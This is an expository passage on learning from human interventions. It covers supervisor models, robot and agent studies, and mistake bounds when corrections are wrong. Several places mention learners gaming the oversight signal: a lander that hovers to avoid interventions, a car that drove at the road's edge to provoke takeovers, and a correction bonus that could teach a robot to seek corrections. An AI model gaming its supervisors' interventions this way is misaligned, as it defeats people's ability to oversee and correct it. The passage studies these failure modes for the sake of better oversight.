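Recent work on real robots also combines interventions with other information about the task. In *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a robotic hand with 16 joints on five tasks, such as grasping a toy brick and opening a drawer. The robot learned to predict when the operator would take over and avoided those situations. The operator took over only when the robot was about to leave its workspace or drop an object, so a hand that never picked anything up could have avoided most interventions. But the robot was also rewarded for success, and it could only make adjustments to a fixed policy learned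 from 15 to 30 demonstrations.

The robot succeeded in 85 to 100 per cent of trials, depending on the task, compared with 60 to 83 per cent for a version that learned from interventions without predicting them. The study had one operator and one training run for each method and task, and the weaker version also did not predict other things, such as how the scene would change. Yin and colleagues kept the predicted risk of a takeover out of the robot's estimates of long-term value, because it reflects the operator's behaviour rather than harm to the task.

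### When avoiding interventions is enough

The positive and negative results are compatible because they depend on where the supervisor intervenes and how strictly. If the supervisor compares every action in every state with the best one and intervenes whenever the loss exceeds ε, a machine that never provokes an intervention loses at most ε/(1−γ) in total. With a small enough ε, avoiding interventions is therefore almost the same as doing the task well.

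The limit soon becomes too loose to be useful as the tolerance grows. The lander's discount factor was 0.99, so tolerances of 1, 3 and 5 allow discounted losses of 100, 300 and 500 points, while a successful landing requires a score of 200. Like the machine that kept putting off its job, the lander can delay landing forever without taking any step that looks bad enough to prompt an intervention.

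Luo and colleagues' simulations also did better than their theorem can explain. They found that a tolerance of about 3 per cent of the value of the supervisor's action worked well, with γ = 0.99. If values stay roughly constant during a run, the tolerated losses can add up to three times the total value, so the theorem guarantees nothing for a machine that usually acts differently from the reference policy. The demonstrations and the supervisor's actions after taking over probably contributed a lot to the good scores.

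A supervisor who steps in only in dangerous states provides no such limit, because being stricter about descents near the ground doesn't affect a lander that never goes there. The machine then has to learn the task from another source, such as a reward for success or a useful earlier policy, unless the supervisor also objects to inaction. Participants in the study by Teegavarapu and colleagues tended to step in when the robot stopped making progress, and a supervisor who did the same would soon correct a hovering lander.

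## When do people actually step in?

Whether a supervisor would correct the hovering lander depends on whether they judge single actions or progress over time. This also affects what a learner can infer from a correction or the lack of one.

### Three models of the supervisor

Researchers have proposed at least three rules for when a person steps in.

| Model | What the person judges | Chance of stepping in |
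|---|---|---|
| Fixed gap | how much better their own action would be than the robot's | high if the gap exceeds ε, low otherwise |
| Probit | how much better their own action would be than the one they expect from the robot | rises gradually with the gap |
| Progress | how much the robot's situation has improved over the last k steps | higher if the improvement is below δ |

RLIF's simulated supervisor follows the fixed-gap rule. Korkmaz and Bıyık use the probit rule, with the effort of intervening as the tolerance. Teegavarapu and colleagues proposed the progress rule after studying how people supervise a robot.

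Suppose a robot arm keeps nudging a can without gripping it. Success is worth 1, γ is 0.99 and success is 50 steps away, so the current state is worth 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.6. Each wasted nudge delays success by one step, which lowers that value by about 0.006. Under the fixed-gap rule with a tolerance of 0.1, the person never objects, but a person who expects some improvement every nine steps objects after nine nudges.

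### What eight supervisors did

Teegavarapu and colleagues recruited eight people with experience controlling robots remotely. Each supervised a simulated arm on three tasks involving picking up, placing or assembling objects. The arm was learning as they watched, and they could take over at any time with a 3D mouse. People controlled the arm for about 40,000 of the roughly 200,000 steps in the 24 runs.

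To score each moment, the researchers trained a separate reference policy for each task and used its value functions as estimates of V* and Q*. The arm received a reward only for completing the task, so these values mainly measure how many steps the arm is from success.

The researchers first compared the value of the robot's action with that of the best action at the same moment. The ratio was nearly the same whether or not people stepped in. Recent progress did differ, because V* had usually levelled off or fallen before people took over. This pattern held for every participant and task.

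According to the paper, participants stepped in when they judged that the robot "was unsuccessful or making insufficient progress". If the researchers gave them that criterion, the finding partly reflects their instructions.

The corrections were often poor. The researchers divided the number of steps to success after the person's action by the number after the best action. The average ratio was 3.16 for corrections and 1.91 for full human demonstrations. One action followed by perfect behaviour would seldom triple the remaining time, so a few extreme cases or errors in the learned values may explain much of the 3.16 average. But other measures also suggest that the corrections were poor. In 83 per cent of takeovers, the robot approached success more slowly than it would have under the reference policy, and in 30 per cent it ended up further away. Depending on the participant, the person's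 action had a higher estimated value than the robot's in only 52 to 70 per cent of corrections.

By the end of training, the robot also preferred actions that differed from the ones people had shown it and had higher estimated values. Teegavarapu and colleagues think the people and the robot had settled on different strategies, such as gripping an object from the left or from the right. The values alone can't show whether a strategy is worse or only different, so this explanation relies on both having succeeded about 70 to 80 per cent of the time.

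### How well the progress rule predicts interventions

The progress rule gives the chance of an intervention at step t as

α if V*(sₜ) − V*(sₜ₋ₖ) < δ, and β otherwise

The researchers tried windows of 1 to 32 steps and thresholds from −0.5 to 0.5, using a single setting for all tasks and participants. The best fit was k = 9 and δ = −0.158. Because this threshold is negative, only a setback meets it, so a robot that stands still does not. If V* starts at 0.6, it has to fall to about 0.44 within nine steps. This means the robot goes from about 51 steps away from success to about 81, for instance by dropping the object. In the simulations, α is 0.60 and β is 0.38, so the simulated supervisor also steps in often when there has been no setback.

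The researchers then compared three rules on human data. Precision is the share of predicted interventions that happened, and recall is the share of actual interventions that the rule predicted.

| Rule | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random, at the human rate | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| Fixed gap | 11.4 | 44.9 |
| Progress | 17.5 | 60.6 |

The progress rule did best, but more than four in five of its predictions were false alarms. The fixed-gap rule also beat chance, so the value of the current action has some relevance. The paper describes both the data used to tune the progress rule and the data used in this test as "held-out", so it is unclear whether they were separate.

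A simulated supervisor is also useful if it shows which learning methods will work with people. To test this, four participants trained six methods on two tasks, and the researchers ranked the methods by their final success rates. They then repeated the training with each simulated supervisor and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6 · (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n(n² − 1))

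where n is the number of methods. The progress rule reproduced the human ranking exactly, so ρ was 1. The fixed-gap rule favoured HG-DAgger, which copies the person's corrections.

Six methods can be ranked in 720 ways, so a random ranking would rarely match. Still, swapping two adjacent methods would lower ρ only to 0.94. Two of the six, RLIF and HIL, failed to learn in the time available when people supervised them, so their order relative to each other may be partly luck. The analysis also relies on a handful of people, who supervised a simulated arm on short tasks.

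### Learning from imperfect corrections

Teegavarapu and colleagues designed their learning method, Q-OIL, for corrections like these. It treats a correction as a hint about where to explore and gives the robot a small bonus for each step under human control. The robot also gets a reward for completing the task, so it doesn't have to work out from the corrections what the person wants.

Such a bonus could teach the robot to seek corrections, as the simulated car in an earlier study learned to drive at the edge of the road so that a person would take over. The bonus was 0.025 in most of the simulations. With γ = 0.99, being corrected forever would be worth 0.025/0.01 = 2.5, more than success, which is worth at most 1.

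To prevent this, the robot learns two value functions. After each step, it moves them towards these targets:

- Task value: reward + γ · (task value of what comes next)
- Optimistic value: reward + bonus + γ · (task value of what comes next)

The robot chooses actions by their optimistic value. Both targets use the task value for what comes next, so the bonus raises the value of only the corrected action, not the mistakes before it. Bonuses become rarer as interventions do. The robot also slightly imitates the person's actions.

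In simulation, Q-OIL performed about equally well with bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5. With a single value function, success fell as the bonus grew.

With the four human supervisors, Q-OIL beat the other methods and needed fewer interventions. On a real robot arm with one supervisor, its success rates on three tasks were 10 to 50 per cent higher than the other methods'. The researchers also fine-tuned a large pretrained model that controlled two arms, and compared Q-OIL with a version without the bonus.

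| Task | Success with the bonus (%) | Success without it (%) | Steps under human control, with the bonus (%) | Steps under human control, without it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a bottle in a backpack's side pocket | 50 | 0 | 18 | 25 |
| Pouring coffee beans into a beaker | 70 | 30 | 11 | 24 |

These results are early, based on 30 test attempts on the first task and 10 on the second. The advantage also depends on the quality of the corrections. When a simulated supervisor never made mistakes, methods that only imitated it did about as well.

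### A gradual reaction to the gap

Korkmaz and Bıyık tested the probit rule on ten people, who supervised a real arm as it pushed an octagonal block through a matching hole. Participants intervened 30 to 40 per cent of the time. The rule predicted their interventions better than always guessing "no intervention", and better than a neural network trained on the earlier interventions.

The robot can apply the rule without knowing any values. Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that the person chooses action a with a probability proportional to e^Q(s, a). The difference between the logarithms of two actions' probabilities then equals the difference between their values:

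ln π(a | s) − ln π(a′ | s) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)

As the robot learns to imitate the person's policy π, it can therefore calculate the gap from the probabilities.

For this arm, the researchers set the effort of intervening to 70 and the spread of the curve to 100. The predicted chance of an intervention is then 24 per cent when there is no gap and reaches 50 per cent only at a gap of 70, so it rises gradually, with no sharp threshold. The researchers chose these settings without measuring anyone's tolerance.

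Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that their model is based only on the present, while a person may wait to see whether the robot recovers. Teegavarapu and colleagues did not test the probit rule on their data, so we don't know which of the two predicts better. A combination is also possible, with the chance of an intervention rising gradually as progress falls short.

Bıyık's *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* argues for such models on the grounds that penalizing every intervention equally loses information about what the person wanted.

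### Showing people what the robot is about to do

Supervisors often have to guess what a robot will do next. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) reduces this guesswork by displaying the robot's predicted path. In its driving simulator, dots show where the car will be over the next ten steps, or one second, if it keeps repeating its current action, and they turn red if that path leads to a collision. The display updates every second, and the person can take over before anything goes wrong.

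The car also learns more from each takeover because its training assumes that the person would prefer their own action to the car's in the present state and in the next few predicted states. Looking too far ahead makes this assumption unreliable, since the right correction now may be wrong half a second later. Four predicted steps worked best for driving.

Five licensed drivers took part in the human experiments. After 10,000 training steps, or about 12 minutes, the car completed 76 per cent of its test drives, and people had controlled it for 29 per cent of the training. The best alternative completed 46 per cent, with people in control 49 per cent of the time. EIL, the method that treats uninterrupted driving as good enough, completed 1 per cent.

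The display doesn't explain all of this improvement. When a program acted as the supervisor, the full method succeeded in 81 per cent of tests, compared with 42 per cent without the lessons about predicted states. Cai and colleagues also argue that the display makes supervision less tiring, but they don't report a measure of effort that separates its effect from the learning method's.

With the display, participants judged the car's predicted path and were to intervene only if it looked unsafe, illegal or different from what they wanted. Silence therefore meant that the next second looked acceptable. If the prediction is wrong, people may not intervene when they should. The program that stood in for people followed a similar rule. It took over if the predicted path included a crash or if the car's average speed over the previous nine steps was too low. In two robot-arm tasks, it took over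 if the total predicted reward over the next ten steps fell below a threshold.

### How people interrupt software agents

Software agents provide far more data about interruptions than robots do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs. A turn lasts from the user's request until the agent stops. Users with about 10 sessions of experience interrupted 5 per cent of turns, and more experienced users interrupted about 9 per cent.

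This doesn't necessarily mean people become less tolerant. New users more often approve each action in advance, which gives them less reason to interrupt. Experienced users more often let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. They may also give it harder tasks.

Anthropic used Claude to classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions:

| Reason | Share of interruptions (%) |
|---|---|
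| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32 |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17 |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7 |
| The user wanted to take the next step themselves | 7 |
| The user changed the requirements | 5 |

The second reason fits the progress rule, but corrections and missing context were almost twice as common. At least 14 per cent of interruptions had nothing to do with an error, because the user already had enough help or wanted to take over the next step. A learner that treated every interruption as evidence of a loss above ε would draw false conclusions from those unrelated to errors.

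Silence is just as hard to interpret. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to share their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted only about 4.5 per cent of turns, but about 46 per cent of the time they complained or corrected the agent after it had finished. A learner that counted uninterrupted work as approved would therefore often be wrong, while one that waited for the user's next message would catch most of these objections. The developers were early adopters, and a language model classified their messages, so the exact shares may differ elsewhere.

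People also differ in how they supervise. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people using an agent to complete 400 tasks on websites. Participants stepped in when the agent made a mistake, got stuck in a loop or ignored a preference, and sometimes before it could do something irreversible. The researchers sorted the participants into four groups. One group never intervened in the recorded tasks, another took over late and usually kept control, and the other two handed control back more often. A model that assumes everyone has the same tolerance for error would describe these groups badly.

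Guo and colleagues also trained models to predict interventions, leaving out the group that never intervened. They scored the models with F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for perfect predictions. The best model scored 0.30, while predicting an intervention at every step scored 0.26.

None of these studies of software agents measured how much value each error lost, so they can't directly test whether people step in only above some threshold of loss. They give good evidence of how often people interrupt and some evidence of why. Evidence on how much loss people tolerate, and over how long, still comes mainly from studies of robots and simulated driving.

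### A tolerance for several steps together

The progress rule still involves a tolerance, but one that applies to a series of actions. Suppose that the only reward comes at the end of the task and that chance plays no part. Write g₁, g₂ and so on for the losses from the last k actions. Then

γᵏ · V*(sₜ) = V*(sₜ₋ₖ) − (g₁ + γg₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹gₖ)

If the robot always takes the best action, the losses are zero and V* grows by a factor of 1/γᵏ as success gets closer. Each loss reduces this growth. A threshold on progress is therefore a threshold on the total recent loss, though the exact level of loss depends on where the robot started.

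With k = 9, γ = 0.99 and a starting value of 0.6, the rule that Teegavarapu and colleagues fitted corresponds to a tolerance of about 0.20 for the nine actions together. Standing still for nine steps loses only about 0.05, so it doesn't trigger the fitted rule. A supervisor who took over whenever V* failed to rise would have a tolerance of about 0.05.

A tolerance of this kind can prevent small errors from building up. If the supervisor always objects when the total loss over k steps exceeds ε, a machine that is never corrected loses at most

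ε / (1 − γᵏ)

over the whole task. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the limit is about 1.2 when k is 9, compared with 10 when the supervisor judges each action separately. Real supervisors react much less reliably than this, so the limit describes an ideal supervisor.

The learner also has to interpret corrections differently. Suppose nine actions in a row each lose 0.02. Together they lose about 0.17, so a supervisor with a tolerance of 0.1 for the whole series objects. A learner that applied the tolerance to the last action alone would wrongly infer that this action lost more than 0.1, and might exclude θ* from its candidate set. It should instead infer that the nine actions together lost more than 0.1.

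The mistake bounds could still apply if the learner treated the nine steps as one choice and the person demonstrated the best behaviour from the state where those steps began. In a simulator, the person can go back to that state. With a real robot, they have to take over from wherever the robot is, so they show how to recover from the errors rather than what the robot should have done nine steps earlier.

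## What happens when a correction is wrong, or the model of the person is?

The mistake bounds assume a supervisor who objects exactly when the loss exceeds ε and then shows something better. The people Teegavarapu and colleagues observed did not reliably do either.

The damage depends on which part of the proof fails. In the argument by Amin and colleagues, θ* remains a candidate after a cut if the person's option is better than the learner's by any amount, but the limit on the number of corrections requires the person's option to be better by more than ε.

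### A tolerance that shifts

Suppose the person usually tolerates losses of up to 0.1 but objects to a loss of 0.02 on a bad day. The correction still points in the right direction, so it doesn't rule out θ*. But the cut can pass much closer to θ*, so it is only guaranteed to keep candidates within 0.01 of θ* in every coordinate, instead of 0.05. If the person never objects to losses below 0.02, the bounds hold with 0.02 in place of ε. For ten weights, this raises the centre-of-gravity learner's limit from 80 corrections to 115. If the person may object to arbitrarily small losses, there is no limit on the number of corrections.

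The October algorithm handles trivial corrections better. It limits the total loss from corrected errors to 127.5, so the person can correct losses above 0.1 at most 1,274 times, even if they also make millions of trivial corrections. The centre-of-gravity proof lacks this protection because trivial corrections can remove the minimum volume that its limit on serious errors also relies on.

If the supervisor misses an error above ε, the limit on corrections still holds, but the error goes uncorrected. If the supervisor catches each such error with probability 0.7, independently of the others, and the limit is 80 corrections, the learner makes at most 80/0.7, or about 114, such errors on average. If the supervisor always overlooks the same kind of error, the learner can repeat it forever, and the total loss has no limit.

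### One wrong correction

A correction that points the wrong way can do permanent damage. In the example with one weight, θ* = 0.28, ε = 0.1 and the learner either acts or abstains. This time it uses only the direction of each correction and cuts its interval at the midpoint, as the ellipsoid algorithm does in higher dimensions.

| Correction | Task reward R | Learner's choice | True worth of acting | Person shows | Interval afterwards |
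|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | act | 0.38 | abstain (wrong) | −1 to 0 |
| 2 | −0.1 | abstain | 0.18 | act | −0.5 to 0 |
| 3 | −0.1 | abstain | 0.18 | act | −0.25 to 0 |
| 4 | −0.1 | abstain | 0.18 | act | −0.125 to 0 |

The first correction removes θ*. If tasks with R = −0.1 keep arriving, the person has to correct every one. The midpoint moves slowly towards 0, but it would have to exceed 0.1 before the learner acted.

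Not every wrong correction removes θ*. Suppose the person's option is worse than the learner's by w, while the learner's estimate makes it worse by a. The same subtraction as in the original proof gives

(θ* − c) · v = a − w

so the cut removes θ* only if w is larger than a. If the estimate is 0.6 and R = −0.2, the learner acts and expects to gain 0.4, though acting is really worth only 0.08. A person who wrongly objects lowers an estimate that was too high anyway.

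### Starting again after a contradiction

A learner that kept the exact inequalities would have detected a conflict at the second correction. The first correction implies that θ* is below −0.1, and the second implies that it is above 0.1. No value satisfies both, but the learner could not determine which correction was wrong.

*Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (Oki and Sakaue, 2026) uses contradictions like this as a sign that something is wrong. The learner sees the person's choice in every round, and the options must have a structure called M-convexity, which includes matroids. Examples are choosing five items out of ten, or choosing cables that connect every building on a site without forming a loop. In these sets, an option is best exactly when no single swap would improve it. If the person takes item 2 and could have swapped it for item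 3, the learner draws an arrow from 2 to 3 to record that item 2 is worth more.

If the person always chooses the best option and no two items have equal weights, the arrows never form a cycle. Suppose the true order is 1, 2, 3, and the person once takes item 3 over item 2 by mistake. The resulting false arrow doesn't matter in a later choice between items 1 and 2. When the person eventually takes item 2 over item 3, the arrows form a cycle, and the learner deletes all of them and starts again.

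Let C be the number of rounds in which the person's choice wasn't the best, however small the shortfall. Each restart requires at least one such round, so there are at most C restarts. Between restarts, the learner estimates the weights with a centre of gravity. Ten items have only 10! possible orders, which limits the number of rounds between restarts in which the learner's choice differs from the person's to about 33. The total loss is therefore at most of order (C+1) · d · log d, and the learner doesn't need to know C.

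This learner could also run only on rounds with corrections, and would then need at most about 33(C+1) corrections for ten items, whatever the tolerance. But a correction to a better option that isn't the best would count as wrong, and the task reward R would have to stay fixed, since changing it can reorder the items.

The restart idea also works for other kinds of options if the learner knows ε. With ten weights and a tolerance ε of 0.1, the centre-of-gravity learner receives at most 80 corrections if each one improves on its choice by more than 0.1. If it receives an 81st, at least one correction did not, so the learner can discard them all and start again. Oki and Sakaue don't propose this rule, but by the same counting, C faulty corrections lead to at most 81C + 80 corrections in total, or 323 if C is 3. Objections to losses below ε count as faulty, so the rule also works if the person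 occasionally corrects a small error. The drawback is that each restart discards the valid corrections too.

In the example with one weight, sound corrections would always leave an interval at least 0.05 wide. The sixth correction leaves an interval only 0.03 wide, so the learner would restart at that point.

### Recovering without a restart

The learners that adjust an estimate and a metric don't rule out any reward function. A wrong correction moves the estimate in the wrong direction, but later corrections can move it back.

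Cai and colleagues call a round corrupted if the person's option is worse than the learner's by the person's own standards. They measure corruption by its size, and C is now the limit on its total. One wrong correction adds to that total at most the amount by which the person's option is worse, divided by the distance between the two options. The learner's total loss in the uncorrupted rounds is then of order d + C.

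The designer has to set an upper limit on C in advance. The algorithm's steps shrink so fast that the estimate can move only a limited distance in total. If wrong corrections push it too far away, it can't get back, and the learner may keep losing in every round even if all later feedback is honest.

Gupta and colleagues avoid this problem because their October algorithm removes old stretches of the metric, which lets the steps grow again. Their conclusion gives a limit of order √d + C that doesn't require knowing C. With the constants from their proof and ten weights between −1 and 1, wrong corrections raise the limit on the loss from sound corrections from 127.5 to 127.5 + 6C. Suppose the person makes five wrong corrections, each showing an option 0.4 worse than the learner's and one unit away from it. C is then at most 2, so the limit on the loss is 139.5. At a tolerance of 0.1, the limit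 on the number of sound corrections rises from 1,274 to 1,394.

### A person who is always slightly wrong

Some people rarely make serious mistakes but never choose quite the best option. Sakaue and colleagues therefore add up how far each of the person's choices falls short of the best one. If this total is D, the learner's total loss is at most of order

d · log T + √(D · d · log T)

The loss here is measured against the person's actual choices. In general, no useful limit is possible on the loss relative to the best options, because a person who always chose an empty option would reveal nothing about θ*.

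The average gap still falls towards zero when the person makes small errors in every round, because D is under a square root. The learner doesn't need to know D, because it runs several copies of the online Newton step with different learning rates and combines their estimates, giving more weight to the copies that have done well.

The limit Sakaue proved in November 2026 also grows only with √D but doesn't depend on T. The learner adds a new, more cautious copy each time the number of rounds doubles. Relative to the best options, the limit is of order √d + D.

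| Result | How it measures the person's errors | Order of the limit on total loss | Requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sakaue and colleagues | total shortfall from the best options (D) | d log T + √(D d log T), relative to the person | bounded weights and options |
| Oki and Sakaue | number of choices that aren't the best (C) | (C+1) d log d | M-convex options, distinct weights |
| Cai and colleagues | total size of the corruption (C) | d + C, in uncorrupted rounds | an upper limit on C |
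| Gupta and colleagues | total size of the corruption (C) | √d + C, in uncorrupted rounds | bounded weights and options |
| Sakaue | total shortfall from the best options (D) | √d + d^(1/4) √D, relative to the person | bounded weights and options |

The choice of measure matters a lot. A thousand choices that each fall short by 0.001 count as 1,000 errors under Oki and Sakaue's measure but add only 1 to D.

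Sakaue also studies random errors in a related problem, where the learner predicts a number and is told whether it was too high or too low. If each answer is correct with a probability of at least (1+κ)/2, the average total error is at most of order √d/κ². No learner can improve on that order if the errors are independent and random. The factor 1/κ² is about 1.6 when 90 per cent of the answers are correct, about 6 at 70 per cent and 625 at 52 per cent. Correcting a robot is a different problem, but only 52 to 70 per cent of the corrections by Teegavarapu and colleagues' participants improved on the robot's action, and this factor changes fastest in that range.

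### Values the machine can't represent

A correction can also mislead the learner when the person is entirely right. Suppose the person cares about something that isn't among the learner's features, and that it changes the comparison between two options by at most h. Let θ* stand for the person's weights on the known features only. A correction then implies

(θ* + R) · v > ε − h

If ε is 0.1 and h is 0.05, the person's option is still better by more than 0.05 on the known features. The centre-of-gravity learner's limit rises only from 80 to 95 corrections. The tolerance therefore gives some protection against minor omissions.

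That protection does not hold when h is larger than ε. Suppose a car has no feature for school days, and its owner wants it to avoid a certain road only on those days. The car represents every morning's task the same way, but the owner corrects it in opposite directions during term and during the holidays. No weights can fit both corrections, so restarting doesn't help.

The contradiction may take a long time to appear, and meanwhile the learner attributes each correction to the features it has. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) describe a robot arm with a feature for its distance from the table but none for its distance from people. When someone pushes the arm away from their body and the push happens to bring it closer to the table, the robot wrongly learns to stay close to the table.

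Their method uses the person's effort to detect such cases. After each push, the robot calculates the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. It then computes

β = k / (2 · (effort of the actual push − effort of the gentlest push))

where effort is the squared size of the push and k is the number of directions in which the person can push. For k = 7, a push with an effort of 3 when 2 would have been enough scores 3.5. If the person used an effort of 30, the score is 0.125. A low score suggests that the person wanted something else, since there was a much easier way to achieve the change that the robot noticed.

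The researchers measured typical scores for pushes that concerned the known features and for pushes that did not. The robot uses these scores to estimate the probability that a new push concerns those features, and changes its weights less when that probability is low. In a user study with a robot arm, this reduced unintended learning.

The robot still doesn't learn what the person wanted, so it may keep moving too close to them. The test also fails when a push about a missing feature is an efficient way to change a known one. For example, someone might push the arm straight down to keep it away from a lamp, and the robot would infer that they wanted it near the table. The test doesn't apply directly to the 2017 protocol, because a demonstration of the best policy has no measure of effort. A learner in that protocol would have to rely on contradictions.

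### How accurate does the model of the person have to be?

Even with the right features, a learner can misjudge how people's behaviour relates to their values. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study learners that choose the reward function under which the observed actions are most probable.

Their negative result applies to any problem with continuous actions, any set of demonstrations and any assumed model of the person. They construct a person whose behaviour is as close to the model as one likes in every state, but the learner still infers a badly wrong reward, with a squared error more than half the largest squared distance between any two candidate reward functions.

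The construction changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the data. For example, the person might have an unusual preference for a steering angle of 12.37 degrees but not for 12.36 or 12.38. Changes this narrow hardly affect the person's overall behaviour, but they affect every action in the learner's data. Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice.

Their positive result requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downwards, as a function of the reward weights, by at least a fixed amount m. This means that if raising a weight has begun to make an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again. Under this condition, the average squared error in the weights is at most

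(2/m) · (average KL divergence between the person and the model)

where the average covers the states that the person visits. If m is 1 and the divergence is 0.02, the average squared error is at most 0.04, which corresponds to an error of about 0.2. An estimate that is off by 0.2 can lose up to 0.4 in a later task.

Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates the condition. But in their tests on grids and in Lunar Lander, small errors in the model of the person didn't cause large errors in the reward. They tested simulated biases, such as short-sightedness and false beliefs about how the environment works, as well as demonstrations from real people.

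A model with a sharp tolerance doesn't meet the condition. Its probability of an objection jumps from 0 to 1 once the loss exceeds ε, so the logarithm of that probability has no steady curve. If the model's tolerance is 0.1 and a real person sometimes objects to a loss of 0.09, the divergence is infinite and the theorem guarantees nothing.

Korkmaz and Bıyık's probit rule, in which the chance of an intervention rises gradually, can meet the condition in simple cases. Suppose there is one unknown weight, the options differ by one unit of that feature, and the gap minus the effort of intervening stays between −3 and 3. Then m is about 0.013, so the squared error can be up to 150 times the divergence. Guaranteeing an average squared error of at most 0.01 would require a divergence below 0.00007. With several weights, the condition fails because a single comparison gives no information about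 directions at right angles to v.

The ellipsoid and centre-of-gravity learners need a much less detailed model of the person because they use only the direction of each correction. A learner that uses more of the evidence can learn faster, but only if its model is right. Suppose again that θ* is 0.28, and that the person objects when the learner abstains at R = −0.2, a loss of only 0.08. The learner can correctly conclude from the direction alone that θ* is above 0.2. If it also assumes that the person objects only to losses above 0.1, it concludes that θ* is above 0.3 and rules out the true value.
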